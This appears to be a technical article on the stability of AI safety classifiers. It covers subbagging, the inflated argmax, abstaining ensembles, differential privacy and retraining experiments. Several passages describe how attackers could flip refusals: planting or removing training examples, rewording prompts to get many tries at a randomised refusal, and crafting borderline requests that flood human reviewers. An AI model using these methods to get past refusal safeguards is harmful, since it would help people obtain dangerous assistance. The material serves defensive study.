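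The score can shift more when several examples change at once. If an attacker chooses *k* examples to remove, only the members that saw none of them are certain to stay the same. The score can therefore shift by as much as the share of members that saw at least one, about 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. This share is less than 0.10 when *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 10, but about 0.94 when *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 4.

For several random removals, we can add up the limits for removing one example at a time. In the running example with *m* = *n*/2, a random removal typically shifts the score by at most 0.005, so 100 random removals typically shift it by at most about 0.5. This holds for every data set, but it is too weak to be very useful.

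*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) proves that the expected shift under subbagging grows at most with the square root of the number of examples removed. This is a better result, but it requires an assumption about the data. For 100 removed examples and *m* = *n*/2, the limit is about 0.05, which is ten times the limit for one example rather than a hundred times.

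However, they assume that the training examples and the test request are independent draws from one source. Red-team data and real attacks seldom meet this condition, so a safety team should probably not rely on the square root.

### Whether subbagging improves on the original procedure

A guarantee of stability is different from a guarantee of improvement, as the older theorem by Elisseeff and colleagues shows. They proved that if removing one of the base procedure's *m* training examples never shifts a score by more than γ, then removing one training example never shifts the subbagged version's score by more than *p* · γ.

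Subbagging may not be more stable than training once on all the data, even though *p* is less than 1, because γ describes a procedure trained on the smaller subsample, and procedures tend to be less stable with less data. Suppose the base procedure has γ = 0.02 with 5,000 examples, drawn from a dataset of 10,000. Subbagging lowers the limit to 0.01. But if the procedure's instability is inversely proportional to the amount of data, training once on all 10,000 examples would also give a limit of 0.01, with one model instead of hundreds.

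Nearest-neighbour classifiers label an input by copying the labels of its most similar training examples. Elisseeff and colleagues found that their limit for an ensemble of these classifiers was no better than for the original classifier, which agrees with Breiman's experiments.

The newer theorem has the advantage of working when γ is large or unknown. But *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that it does not imply an improvement either. Subbagging can even reduce stability in contrived cases. For example, a procedure that memorises when it has fewer than 6,000 examples and otherwise returns the same score for everything is perfectly stable on the full 10,000 but unstable on subsamples of 5,000.

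In practice, subbagging seems to help most when the original procedure is unstable. *Stability via resampling* (2024), a follow-up by Soloff, Barber and Willett, tested it on four statistical problems, with subsamples of half the data. Subbagging reduced the average squared shift in all four. But in one of the group's earlier simulations, a simple classifier trained on 1,000 examples was already stable, and subbagging barely changed its stability.

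A team that fine-tunes a language model as a safety classifier usually won't know in advance which of these situations it is in, and Barber and colleagues' results on testing suggest that it can't easily find out. That is a good argument for subbagging even where the improvement is uncertain. The limit on the score's shift depends only on *n* and *m*, so the team can calculate it before training any members.

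## Why a stable score does not make a stable decision

Subbagging limits how far one training example can move a score, but a tiny shift across a threshold can still flip the decision. This happens with the classifier that memorises its data. When each member trains on 5,000 of the 10,000 examples, a request that appears once in the data scores exactly 0.5, the share of members that trained on it, so the system complies. If the developer removes any one of the other 9,999 examples, the score rises to 5,000/9,999, or about 0.50005, and the system refuses.

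A different threshold doesn't help, because a memoriser with slightly different scores could land exactly on the new one.

Real classifiers show a milder form of the problem. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* trained classifiers to assign one of five causes of death from interviews with relatives, and removed one record at a time from the 6,115 training records. For a subbagged ensemble of 500 simple neural networks, the predicted probabilities moved by only 0.010 on average. Yet for the most ambiguous of the 1,726 test cases, 91% of the removals changed the label. Some of this instability probably comes from the random choice of subsamples. For another classifier, labels changed almost as often when only the subsamples differed, and the worst case was no better with 2,500 members than with 500.

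### Every yes-or-no rule flips somewhere

Better averaging cannot completely solve this problem. A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same request after training on the same data. Suppose such a system refuses a request after training on data set A but complies after training on data set B. We can turn A into B by replacing one example at a time, with at most 10,000 replacements. Since the answer changes between A and B, at least one of those replacements must flip it.

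Hopkins and Moran (2025) use this argument in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* to explain why any sufficiently stable procedure is either randomised or constant. A constant classifier gives the same answers whatever data it trains on, so training it is pointless.

The argument proves only that a flip exists somewhere, and the developer's actual data may be far from it. For the weapon request with a score of 0.93, no single removal can bring the score near 0.5 when *m* = *n*/2. Some yes-or-no systems are also very stable on average. For example, a single memoriser trained on all the data changes its answer to a given request for at most one of the 10,000 removals.

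But a guarantee for every base model can't rely on such luck. The decision depends only on the score. If it changes as the score rises from 0 to 1 in tiny steps, it must change between two neighbouring scores. Some base model will produce an ensemble whose score falls there, as the memoriser's did at 0.5.

Results are similar for a stricter standard, which requires two teams to get identical classifiers when they independently collect data from the same source and run the same deterministic procedure. Hopkins and Moran report that for any non-trivial task, no procedure can guarantee more than a 50% chance of this. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) shows that for some tasks the limit is as low as 1%. The paper also shows a way around the limit by accepting any classifier from a short list fixed before anyone collects the data.

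A safety system can address unstable decisions in two ways. It can randomise its answer, for example by refusing with a probability equal to the score, an approach related to differential privacy. Or it can give a third answer when a request is borderline.

### Returning both labels

Soloff, Barber and Willett chose the third answer. Their classifier returns a set of labels, usually just one, but the set can contain several when the scores are close. They say a classifier has selection stability δ if, for every data set of size *n* and every test input, at most a fraction δ of the data points are ones whose individual removal produces a set that shares no label with the original.

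This requires a decision rule that tolerates small shifts in the scores. A rule is ε-compatible if it returns sets with at least one label in common whenever two lists of scores are less than ε apart. (The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each label's score.) Subbagging keeps the scores within ε for all but a fraction δ of the removals. Whenever the scores stay within ε, a compatible rule returns sets that overlap, so the combination has selection stability δ.

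The usual rule, called the argmax, picks the label with the highest score. Soloff and colleagues replace it with the inflated argmax, which returns every label that could become a clear winner if the scores moved by a distance of less than ε. A label is a clear winner if its score is at least ε/√2 higher than every other label's.

Suppose there are only two labels. If "harmful" has a score of *s*, then "harmless" has 1 − *s*, and a shift of *d* in *s* moves the pair by a distance of √2 · *d*. For ε = 0.05, "harmful" is a clear winner when *s* is at least 0.5177. A distance of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of 0.0354 in *s*, so the rule includes "harmful" whenever *s* is above 0.5177 − 0.0354 = 0.4823. By symmetry, it includes "harmless" whenever *s* is below 0.5177. In general, it returns both labels when *s* is within ε/(2√2) of 0.5. The cleaning-products request at 0.51 therefore gets both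 labels, and the weapon request gets only "harmful".

The main theorem combines this rule with subbagging. For *L* labels and any base model, the resulting classifier has selection stability

δ = (1/ε²) · (1 − 1/*L*)/(*n* − 1) · *p*/(1 − *p*).

In the running example, with ε = 0.05 and *m* = *n*/2, δ is about 0.02. For any given request, there are at most 200 of the 10,000 training examples whose individual removal can switch the answer between "refuse only" and "comply only". Adding more labels at most doubles δ, however many there are. The formula assumes an average over all possible subsamples. A finite ensemble adds an error term, which is negligible only when the ensemble has far more members than there are training examples.

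A wider band of borderline scores gives a stronger guarantee:

| ε | Scores that return both labels | Examples that can reverse the answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.493 to 0.507 | 1,250 |
| 0.05 | 0.482 to 0.518 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 0.465 to 0.535 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 0.429 to 0.571 | 12 |

A wide enough band even protects against an attacker who chooses which example to remove. By the same calculation as for the weapon request, when *m* = *n*/2, no single removal can lower a score from above 2/3 to 1/3 or less. So a band from 1/3 to 2/3 is just wide enough to prevent any single removal from reversing the decision. The same band protects against a single planted example, because planting an example is the reverse of removing one. If each member trains on only 100 examples, a band 0.01 wide is enough.

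### Whether a narrower band would do

Soloff and colleagues prove that the inflated argmax returns a single label at least as often as any other rule that is ε-compatible, treats all labels alike and always includes the label with the highest score.

Suppose there are two labels and a rule returns only "harmful" at a score of 0.51. If it treats the labels alike, it must return only "harmless" at 0.49. But the scores differ by 0.02 on each label, so the distance between them is about 0.028. That is less than 0.05, so the rule isn't compatible. The same conflict arises for every score inside the band.

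A safety team may not want to treat the labels alike, since letting a harmful request through can be much worse than refusing a harmless one. The guarantee doesn't require equal treatment. With two labels, it depends on the band's width rather than its position, so the team can centre the band on any threshold, such as the 0.43 of the Bangla guard described earlier.

With two labels, the inflated argmax is the same as a simpler rule that returns every label within a fixed margin of the top score. The choice between them matters for classifiers with many labels, such as one that sorts requests into detailed categories of harm. In Soloff and colleagues' simulations with random scores, the inflated argmax returned sets about 78% as large as the simpler rule's for 25 labels and 48% as large for 100.

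*Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) applies the same combination to the choice between statistical models. It finds that taking the model chosen most often across the subsamples gives only limited gains in stability.

### Abstaining when a vote is close

Allowing the ensemble to abstain as a third answer also helps with variation from random seeds, since a majority vote does little for requests near an even split. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) train each member with a different seed and let the members vote. The ensemble returns the top label only if a statistical test shows that the label's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains.

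They prove that, for any input, the probability that the ensemble contradicts the training procedure's most common label is at most α, the significance level of the test. Two separately trained ensembles therefore give conflicting labels with probability at most 2α. If abstentions also count as disagreement, the average disagreement rate is at most 2(α + β), where β is an upper bound on the share of inputs on which an ensemble abstains.

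With α = 0.05, a selective ensemble of 11 members answers only when at least 10 agree. If each member refuses a request with probability 0.55, two such ensembles give opposite answers less than 0.01% of the time, compared with 46% for plain majority votes. However, each ensemble abstains about 98% of the time. Even when each member refuses with probability 0.8, the ensemble abstains about two thirds of the time. The method is therefore practical only if most requests are far from the borderline. That was largely true in the experiments by Black and colleagues, where ensembles of ten models usually abstained on 1% to 5% of inputs.

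Like plain voting over seeds, the method needs independent members and doesn't protect against a planted example.

### What a refusal system does with a borderline request

A chatbot can't both refuse and comply, so the developer has to decide what happens when the classifier returns both labels. The cautious choice is to refuse, but that only moves the threshold to 0.482, above which the system refuses every request. A tiny shift in the score can still flip the decision on a request that scores 0.483, so the guarantee no longer applies to the decision. Complying with all borderline requests moves the threshold to 0.518 instead.

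Sending borderline requests to a human or a stronger model keeps the guarantee that, for any given request, at most 200 of the 10,000 removals can turn an automatic refusal into automatic compliance. The user's final answer can still flip, though. Suppose the cleaning-products question scores 0.519 and a reviewer would allow it. The system refuses it automatically, but if a removal lowers the score to 0.517, the question goes to the reviewer and the user gets an answer. A harmful request that the reviewer would refuse flips at the lower edge of the band, below which the system complies without review. No deterministic system that always ends in yes or no can avoid such flips entirely. But when the answer does flip, a reviewer has seen the request before or after the removal, except in the case of the few influential removals.

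The third answer also has to lie between the other two. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard for AI agents that lets an action go ahead, asks the user or refuses. It refuses if "refuse" is the most probable of the three answers. Otherwise it ignores "refuse" and compares the other two. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for going ahead, 0.10 for asking and 0.45 for refusing. The guard refuses, but if the probability of refusing drops slightly, it can let the action go ahead without asking anyone. Chen and colleagues did not design the guard for this kind of stability, but it shows that having three possible answers does not guarantee a stable decision.

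Reviews also cost money and take attention. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a formula for systems that pass some queries to a larger model. If the first stage costs 1 per query, the larger model costs ρ, and a share *r* of queries goes to it, the average cost per query is 1 + ρ*r*. Passing 2% of queries to a model that costs 50 times as much would therefore double the average cost. For an ensemble of hundreds of members, however, one call to a stronger model may be relatively cheap.

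Human attention is harder to get. Chen and colleagues warn that users who are routinely interrupted learn to approve even the most consequential alerts without checking them. Asking less often is also risky. In their tests, the model that asked least often about safe actions also failed to ask about more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

No theorem limits how many requests fall inside the review band around 0.5. In the clothing-image tests by Soloff and colleagues, fewer than 2% of images got more than one label, but a poor classifier could score every request 0.5 and send them all to review. An attacker who finds wordings that score close to 0.5 could also send reviewers more requests than they can handle.

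### Stricter ways to count agreement

Selection stability counts "both" as agreeing with either single label. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* compares this definition, which it calls disjoint, with two stricter ones. The overlap definition divides the number of shared labels by the size of the smaller set. The Jaccard definition divides it by the number of distinct labels across the two sets. For both stricter definitions, instability is 1 minus the average ratio over all removals.

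For the neural network in the cause-of-death study, the results depend heavily on how instability is defined. With subbagging and the inflated argmax, its worst instability on any test case was 0.002 under the disjoint definition, 0.022 under overlap and 0.493 under Jaccard. With subbagging and the ordinary argmax, it was 0.908 under all three. Average Jaccard instability was 0.012 with the inflated argmax and 0.011 without it. The inflated argmax therefore prevented nearly all outright contradictions, but the returned sets still changed about as much on average.

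The study recommends the overlap definition for most purposes. For a yes-or-no system, however, the overlap and disjoint definitions give identical results, because the set containing both labels always includes any single label. Only the Jaccard definition counts a change from "refuse only" to "both" as instability, with a value of one half.

Soloff and colleagues leave guarantees for stricter measures such as Jaccard as an open problem. With two labels, any such guarantee that holds for every base model would have to be weak. If a deterministic rule changes its answer at some score between 0 and 1, a base model that memorises its training data can give a request almost exactly that score. Nearly every removal of a training example then changes the returned set, so the Jaccard instability is at least about 0.5. A developer can keep most removals from reversing an automatic decision, but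 some requests will still move in and out of review after very small changes to the training data.

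## Differential privacy as a stronger form of stability

If a system draws its answer at random, altering one training example can change the probability that it refuses. Differential privacy limits how much that probability can change. Researchers developed it to protect the people whose records are in a data set, since outputs that hardly depend on one record can't reveal much about it.

A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private with parameters η and δ if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible outputs,

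P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ exp(η) · P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ.

With δ = 0, altering one example multiplies the probability of any output by at most exp(η), which is about 1.1 for η = 0.1 and 2.7 for η = 1. (Here δ is a small extra probability, not a share of the training examples as in average-case stability.)

In the standard use of the definition, the output is the whole trained model. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, instead apply it to a single answer, so the answer to each request must satisfy the inequality but the model behind it need not. They call this private prediction, and it suits companies that let users query a model without giving them a copy. The guarantee no longer helps if the model's parameters leak.

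### What the definition adds to uniform stability

The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring data sets, so it still holds when an attacker chooses which example to alter, what to replace it with and which request to send afterwards. In the running example, average-case stability exempts up to 100 of the 10,000 labelled requests, while differential privacy exempts none. Differential privacy also applies directly to the answer the user receives.

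When η = 0, the inequality prevents any single example from changing the probability of an answer by more than δ. *PAC learning with stable and private predictions* (Dagan and Feldman, 2020) points out that this is exactly uniform stability. Subbagging therefore meets the definition with η = 0 and δ = *p* if the system refuses with probability equal to the ensemble's score.

A limit on the ratio is more useful than an additive limit when failures are rare. Suppose a system complies with the weapon request with probability 0.0003. Under uniform stability with δ = 0.01, changing one example could raise that to 0.0103, more than thirty times as much. Under differential privacy with η = 0.01 and δ = 0, the probability could rise only to about 0.000303. An answer that is differentially private with δ = 0 is also uniformly stable, with an additive limit of exp(η) − 1.

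### One vote per shard, then a weighted draw

Dwork and Feldman get private answers from an ordinary training procedure by splitting the data into shards and training one model on each. The models vote, and the system draws its answer at random, with each label's probability proportional to exp(η × votes / 2).

Suppose the developer splits the 10,000 requests into 20 shards of 500, and 18 members vote to refuse the weapon request while 2 vote to comply. With η = 1, refusing has weight exp(9) ≈ 8,103 and complying has weight exp(1) ≈ 2.7, so the system complies with probability 0.0003.

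As in plain shard voting, altering one example can switch at most one vote, whatever the data or the model. A switched vote multiplies one label's weight by exp(η/2) and divides the other's by the same factor. The odds therefore change by a factor of at most exp(η), and the probability of either answer changes by no larger a factor.

Applying the limit *k* times gives a factor of exp(*k*η) for *k* altered examples. The table shows the result for the weapon request if every altered example switches a vote towards compliance.

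| Altered examples | Votes to refuse and to comply | Chance of complying | General limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 17 to 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 15 to 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 13 to 7 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 10 to 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 9 to 11 | 0.73 | none |

Changing eight examples, fewer than one in a thousand, raises the general limit to practically 1, so it no longer rules anything out. A nonzero δ weakens the guarantee further, because Dwork and Feldman's group bound multiplies δ by *k* · exp(η(*k* − 1)), where *k* is the number of changed examples. With η = 1, a δ of one in 100,000 grows to nearly 0.09 after eight changes.

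A smaller η slows this growth but makes the answers more random. At η = 0.1, the system would comply with the weapon request 31% of the time despite an 18 to 2 vote to refuse. A larger η brings the draw closer to a plain majority vote, which would always refuse this request until eight votes had switched. So the weighted draw isn't an obvious improvement for clear-cut requests.

It helps more when the vote is close. If the members split 10 to 10 and one vote switches, the chance of refusal moves from 50% to 73% or 27% at η = 1, whereas a majority vote could flip from one certain answer to the other. At η = 0.1 the chance moves by only 2.5 percentage points, but the user still gets an answer that is close to random.

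### How much data the guarantee costs

With more shards, each member has fewer examples. Dwork and Feldman's accuracy theorem uses 6 · ln(4/α)/η shards, rounded up, where α is the error rate the developer will accept. For α = 0.05 and η = 1, this is 27 shards, each with about 370 of the 10,000 requests. For η = 0.1, it is 263 shards with about 38 requests each, and each member would still have to reach an error rate of 1.25%.

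The general results describe how the required amount of data grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They use the VC dimension, *d*, which measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way.

When some classifier in the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs about *d*/α examples. Private prediction needs about *d*/(ηα), and Dwork and Feldman prove that no method can do substantially better for every data source. Setting η = 0.1 therefore requires roughly ten times as much data as ordinary learning.

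Labels for safety classifiers are often disputed, so the case in which no classifier is perfect is more relevant. Here α is the excess error over the best classifier in the family. Ordinary learning needs about *d*/α² examples, and Dwork and Feldman's method, which adds noise to the members' average, needs *d*/(ηα³). Dagan and Feldman reduce this to *d*/(ηα²) and give a second method that needs *d*²/(ηα) + *d*/α².

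Uniform stability requires fewer examples than differential privacy. To keep any example from changing an answer's probability by more than γ, with excess error α, Dagan and Feldman need about *d*/(γα) + *d*/α² examples. The two terms are equal when γ = α, so a limit of 0.01 at an excess error of 0.01 requires about as many examples as learning without the limit, ignoring constant factors.

Their method for this uses a random part of the data to draw up a list of candidate classifiers, then picks one at random, favouring those with few errors on the full data. It doesn't average models, so ensembling is not the most data-efficient route to stability in theory. But the list can grow exponentially with *d*, which makes the method impractical for a neural network, whereas a developer can train a model on each shard with ordinary tools.

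We can't use these formulas to calculate a number of labelled requests for a language model, because *d* is unknown and probably enormous. The accuracy results, but not the privacy guarantee, also assume that the training examples and later requests are drawn independently from the same source.

Protecting the whole model can require far more data. Dagan and Feldman give the example of classifiers that put a single cut-off on a line. Their VC dimension is 1, yet no finite number of examples is enough to learn them if the model itself must be private.

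### Why averaging needs added randomness

Averaging the members' scores and applying a threshold is deterministic, so it is not differentially private unless the answer never changes. By Hopkins and Moran's argument, if a deterministic system's answer can change, some two neighbouring data sets give different answers. The probability of compliance is then 0 for one and 1 for the other, and the inequality becomes 1 ≤ exp(η) · 0 + δ. This requires δ = 1, which makes the guarantee empty.

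Refusing with a probability equal to the average score doesn't improve η either, as Dagan and Feldman note about naive averaging. The memorising classifier shows why. With subbagging, adding one example can raise its probability of refusing a request from 0 to *p*. Any multiple of 0 is still 0, so δ must be at least *p* however large η is.

One remedy is to switch the final answer at random with a small probability, so that neither answer is ever extremely rare. Dagan and Feldman use this to turn uniform stability into privacy. If changing one example can shift a probability by at most 0.01 and the system switches 5% of its answers, each answer always has a probability of at least 0.05, and changing one example can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1.2, which gives η of about 0.18. This is unacceptable for a safety system, because it would comply with at least 5% of even the clearest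 harmful requests.

Adding noise to the score before applying the threshold works much better. Dwork and Feldman use Laplace noise, whose large values are exponentially rare. If no single example can change the score by more than *p*, noise with scale *p*/η makes the score private, and thresholding it preserves the guarantee.

Suppose each member trains on 100 of the 10,000 requests, so that *p* = 0.01, and the ensemble averages over all possible subsamples. With η = 1, the noise almost never pushes the weapon request's score of 0.93 below the threshold of 0.5. It pushes the cleaning-products request's score of 0.51 below the threshold 18% of the time. If an altered example lowers that score to 0.50, this rises to 50%, which is the full factor of 2.7 that η = 1 permits. With *p* = 0.5, the noise is fifty times larger, and the system would comply with the weapon request 21% of the time.

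Small subsamples thus allow privacy with little effect on the decision for any request whose score stays far from the threshold. But members trained on only 100 requests might no longer give the weapon request a score of 0.93.

The random choice of subsamples already provides a little privacy without added noise. Liu, Jia and Gong (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Differential Privacy of Bagging*, proved this for any base model. If *N* members each train on *m* of the *n* examples, drawn without replacement, the whole set of members is differentially private with

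η = ln((*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 − *Nm*)) and δ = *Nm*/*n*.

For 20 members with 100 requests each, η is about 0.22 and δ is 0.20. This δ is the chance that at least one member trains on a given example, so it grows with the number of members. With 500 requests each, it reaches 1. Liu and colleagues also prove that no smaller δ holds for every base model, whatever η is.

A δ of 0.20 leaves a 20% chance that a planted example gets into the ensemble, and the guarantee doesn't limit its effect if it does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even the smallest δ their method allows, 1/*n*, gives a weak guarantee, because it allows a few examples to be exposed completely. Their most striking comparison uses a δ of 0.18 for both methods, which is far too high for a serious guarantee. In that comparison, on a standard image-recognition test, a single model trained on a random subsample reached 79.55% accuracy,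 against 30.63% for a method that adds noise during training.

### Asking a random system again

Randomising the answer weakens refusals because a user can ask again. With the vote of 18 to 2, each attempt has a 0.0003 probability of getting a compliant answer, and 1,000 independent attempts have about a 28% chance of getting at least one. Altering one training example raises this chance to about 60%, and altering three makes success almost certain. With a closer vote of 14 to 6, 100 attempts have an 84% chance of getting at least one compliant answer even with the original data.

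The privacy guarantee also weakens as more answers are given. Under the simplest rule for combining guarantees, the η values of separate answers add up, so 1,000 answers with η = 1 have a joint η of 1,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee.

The developer could fix the randomness for each prompt by having the system compute a number between 0 and 1 from the prompt's text and a secret key. The system would refuse if the number is below the refusal probability, so resending the same text would always give the same answer. Altering a training example would flip that answer only if the number lies between the old and new refusal probabilities. When the vote changes from 18–2 to 17–3, this happens with probability 0.0006.

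This is probably worth doing, but an attacker can easily get around it. Adding a space or a typo produces a new number, so 1,000 trivial rewordings again give the attacker 1,000 attempts. A wording that works will also keep working, and the attacker can share it. Ignoring spaces and capital letters would help a little, but an attacker could still swap in synonyms.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, consider deriving random numbers from the prompt in a related privacy method. They show that their privacy bound holds even if an attacker can predict the numbers and search for a favourable prompt. But the bound limits only what the answers reveal about the training data. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs just one favourable prompt, and the bound does not prevent the attacker from finding it.

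Another option is to use the randomness once, before deployment. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) does this for databases that a language model consults when it answers. The method generates an artificial version of the documents under differential privacy, which the system can then use for any number of queries with no further privacy loss.

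A safety team could similarly train its classifier on privately generated examples. The finished classifier would be deterministic, and the guarantee would cover everything an attacker does with it, including a search through thousands of wordings. Altering one original example could raise the chance that such a search succeeds to at most exp(η) times its original value, plus δ. This suits refusals better than randomizing each answer separately, but it requires protecting the whole model, which is more demanding. The guarantee is also useless if the search would nearly always succeed anyway.

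### Systems that generate text privately

Researchers have built private prediction into language models, mainly to stop them from revealing the text they were trained on. A reply consists of hundreds of tokens, and each one uses up part of the privacy budget because it depends on the private data.

The earlier systems limit this loss by mixing the members' predictions with those of a public model that never saw the private data. *Submix* (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits the private text into disjoint parts and trains two models on separate halves of each part. The public model gets more weight when the two disagree. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduces PMixED, which moves each of 80 members' predictions towards the public model's until they are within a set distance, then averages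 a random selection of them and draws a token from the average.

Both groups tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. SubMix kept about 60% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Its perplexity was 26.9 over 1,024 predictions, compared with 37.5 for the public model and 20.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. PMixED kept about half of the improvement, with a perplexity of 31.95, compared with 38.63 for the public model and 25.11 for ordinary fine-tuning.

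PMixED has the stronger guarantee. Its η = 8 and δ = 0.00001 apply to all 1,024 predictions together, and it covers the removal of a member's entire shard. But exp(8) is nearly 3,000, enough to turn a probability of 0.0003 into near certainty. Ginart and colleagues report a privacy loss of 2 for SubMix, but on a different scale. The conversion they cite would make it about 13.5 at the same δ, and they use a relaxed definition that depends on the actual data. Once the privacy budget runs out, SubMix uses only the public model. PMixED also limits the number of predictions, which Flemings and colleagues call perhaps its biggest limitation.

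Newer systems lose less quality but give weaker kinds of guarantee. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) run one model, Gemma 2 2B, on many prompts that contain different private records, and use the results to generate synthetic text. They group similar records and take the median of the token scores instead of the mean. When most of the scores agree, adding or removing one record barely changes the median.

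On news articles, this gave a privacy loss of 2.5, whereas the older averaging method had used 10. A classifier trained on the artificial text was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for one trained on real articles. The artificial text scored 0.71 on a measure of resemblance to the originals, while a second sample of real text scored 0.87. However, Amin and colleagues compute the privacy loss from the actual records and the text produced, so a developer learns it only after the text is generated and can't promise a level in advance for every data set.

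Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system, from September 2026, is closer to subbagging. They fine-tune 128 versions of GPT-2 on overlapping sets of articles, with each article in exactly half of the sets. The system treats one randomly chosen version as the real one and adds noise to its vote for the next token according to how much the 128 versions disagree. The versions agreed completely on 83% of tokens, which needed no noise.

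The system kept 74% of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning when each version voted for its most likely token, and 84% when the system sampled tokens. After a million tokens, an attacker guessing whether a given article was in the real version's training set would be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the same limit on such guesses, the system kept 98% of the possible gain, while PMixED kept at most 56%, falling to between 1% and 3% over a million tokens. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's data set was too small to run PMixED with more than 32 members, and more might have helped it. Their own system generated text about five times more slowly than a single model.

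The paper states that differential privacy is a stronger guarantee than its own, PAC privacy. PAC privacy averages over a random choice of training set, so it doesn't limit the effect of an example that an attacker chose. It also doesn't control what the system outputs. When half of the versions were forced to memorise a certain string, the system produced it about half the time, whether or not the real version had memorised it, so an observer learned nothing about the training data but still saw the string.

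All four groups measured privacy and the quality of text or predictions, but none counted refusals. A refusal could be easier to protect than a paragraph, since a classifier like Llama Guard gives its verdict in one token and the ensemble members would probably agree on most clearly harmful requests. But attackers could look for the few requests on which the members disagree.

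## Experiments that retrain classifiers after removing data

The proofs cover every classifier, including contrived ones like the memoriser. To measure an ordinary classifier's stability, researchers train it, retrain it without one example, and compare the two models' predictions on the same inputs.

Researchers usually remove one training example, retrain the classifier, and repeat this for several hundred randomly chosen examples. The instability of a test input is the share of removals after which the answer contradicts the original one. The average instability over all test inputs describes typical behaviour, and the maximum is the instability of the most fragile input. The theorem for subbagging with the inflated argmax covers every test input, so the maximum is the relevant comparison.

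Retraining a 500-member ensemble after each of 500 removals would mean training 250,000 models. A shortcut that takes less computation is to train one large pool of members and, for each removed example, average only the members that were not trained on it. If each member trains on half of the data, about half of the pool can be used for each example. The shortcut fails when many examples are removed at once. If ten are removed, only about one member in a thousand will have been trained on none of them.

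### Clothing images

Soloff and colleagues ran this experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. They trained a small neural network on 60,000 pictures, tested it on another 10,000 and repeated the training after each of 500 random removals. Their ensemble had 1,000 members, each trained on half of the pictures. They set ε = 0.05 for the inflated argmax, which returns several labels when their scores are close.

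| Method | Worst instability | Correct single label | Labels per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, top label | 1.000 | 87.9% | 1.000 |
| One network, inflated argmax | 1.000 | 87.3% | 1.015 |
| Subbagging, top label | 0.966 | 89.3% | 1.000 |
| Subbagging, inflated argmax | 0.000 | 88.6% | 1.018 |

A worst instability of 1.000 means that for at least one picture, all 500 retrained networks disagreed with the original. The original network's answer was probably a fluke that any small change to the training run would have changed, because it is unlikely that each of 500 pictures chosen at random from 60,000 was decisive.

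Neither remedy was enough alone. Subbagging made the predictions for most pictures much more stable, but a few still flipped after nearly every removal. With both remedies, none of the 10,000 pictures got a contradictory answer after any of the 500 removals.

The combination also gave the correct single label slightly more often than the original network, because subbagging raised accuracy more than the inflated argmax lowered it. The extra labels mostly went to hard pictures. When the inflated argmax returned several labels including the correct one, the top label was correct only 47% of the time. A more common rule, which adds labels until their probabilities sum to 0.8, returned 1.36 labels per picture on the same ensemble and gave the correct single label for only 70.4% of pictures.

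Finding no contradictions is strong evidence but not proof. For any one picture, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% and still plausibly produce none in 500 random removals. By coincidence, 0.6% is also the level the theorem guarantees here for an average over all possible subsamples. For an ensemble of only 1,000 members, the proved limit is too loose to exclude anything, so the evidence for this ensemble comes from the experiment.

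### Classifiers that subbagging makes less stable

The results on cause-of-death data are less favorable. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* compared nine classifiers before and after subbagging with 500 members. The data came from interviews in India, Mexico, Tanzania and the Philippines. All the test cases came from the Dar es Salaam site, which the study kept out of the training data.

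Of the nine classifiers, a neural network and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) were unstable to begin with, and subbagging helped both. The other seven were already very stable, and subbagging made all of them worse. The table shows six of the nine.

| Classifier | Average instability, before and after subbagging | Worst instability, before and after subbagging | Worst with inflated argmax added |
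|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.155 → 0.011 | 0.986 → 0.908 | 0.022 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.159 → 0.003 | 1.000 → 0.826 | 0.000 |
| Decision tree | 0.002 → 0.013 | 0.158 → 0.914 | 0.190 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.082 → 0.980 | 0.182 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.000 → 0.019 | 0.284 → 0.976 | 0.028 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 → 0.005 | 0.210 → 0.720 | 0.285 |

The harm comes from the finite number of members. Each member is trained without half of the records, a far larger change than removing one, so scores can differ considerably between members even for a classifier whose scores barely change when one record is removed. Averaging over 500 members leaves some of that variation, so a new draw of subsamples gives a slightly different average. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, removing one record changed the predicted probabilities by 0.001 on average without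 subbagging and by 0.012 with it. Drawing new subsamples without removing any record changed the subbagged classifier's labels almost as often as removing one did.

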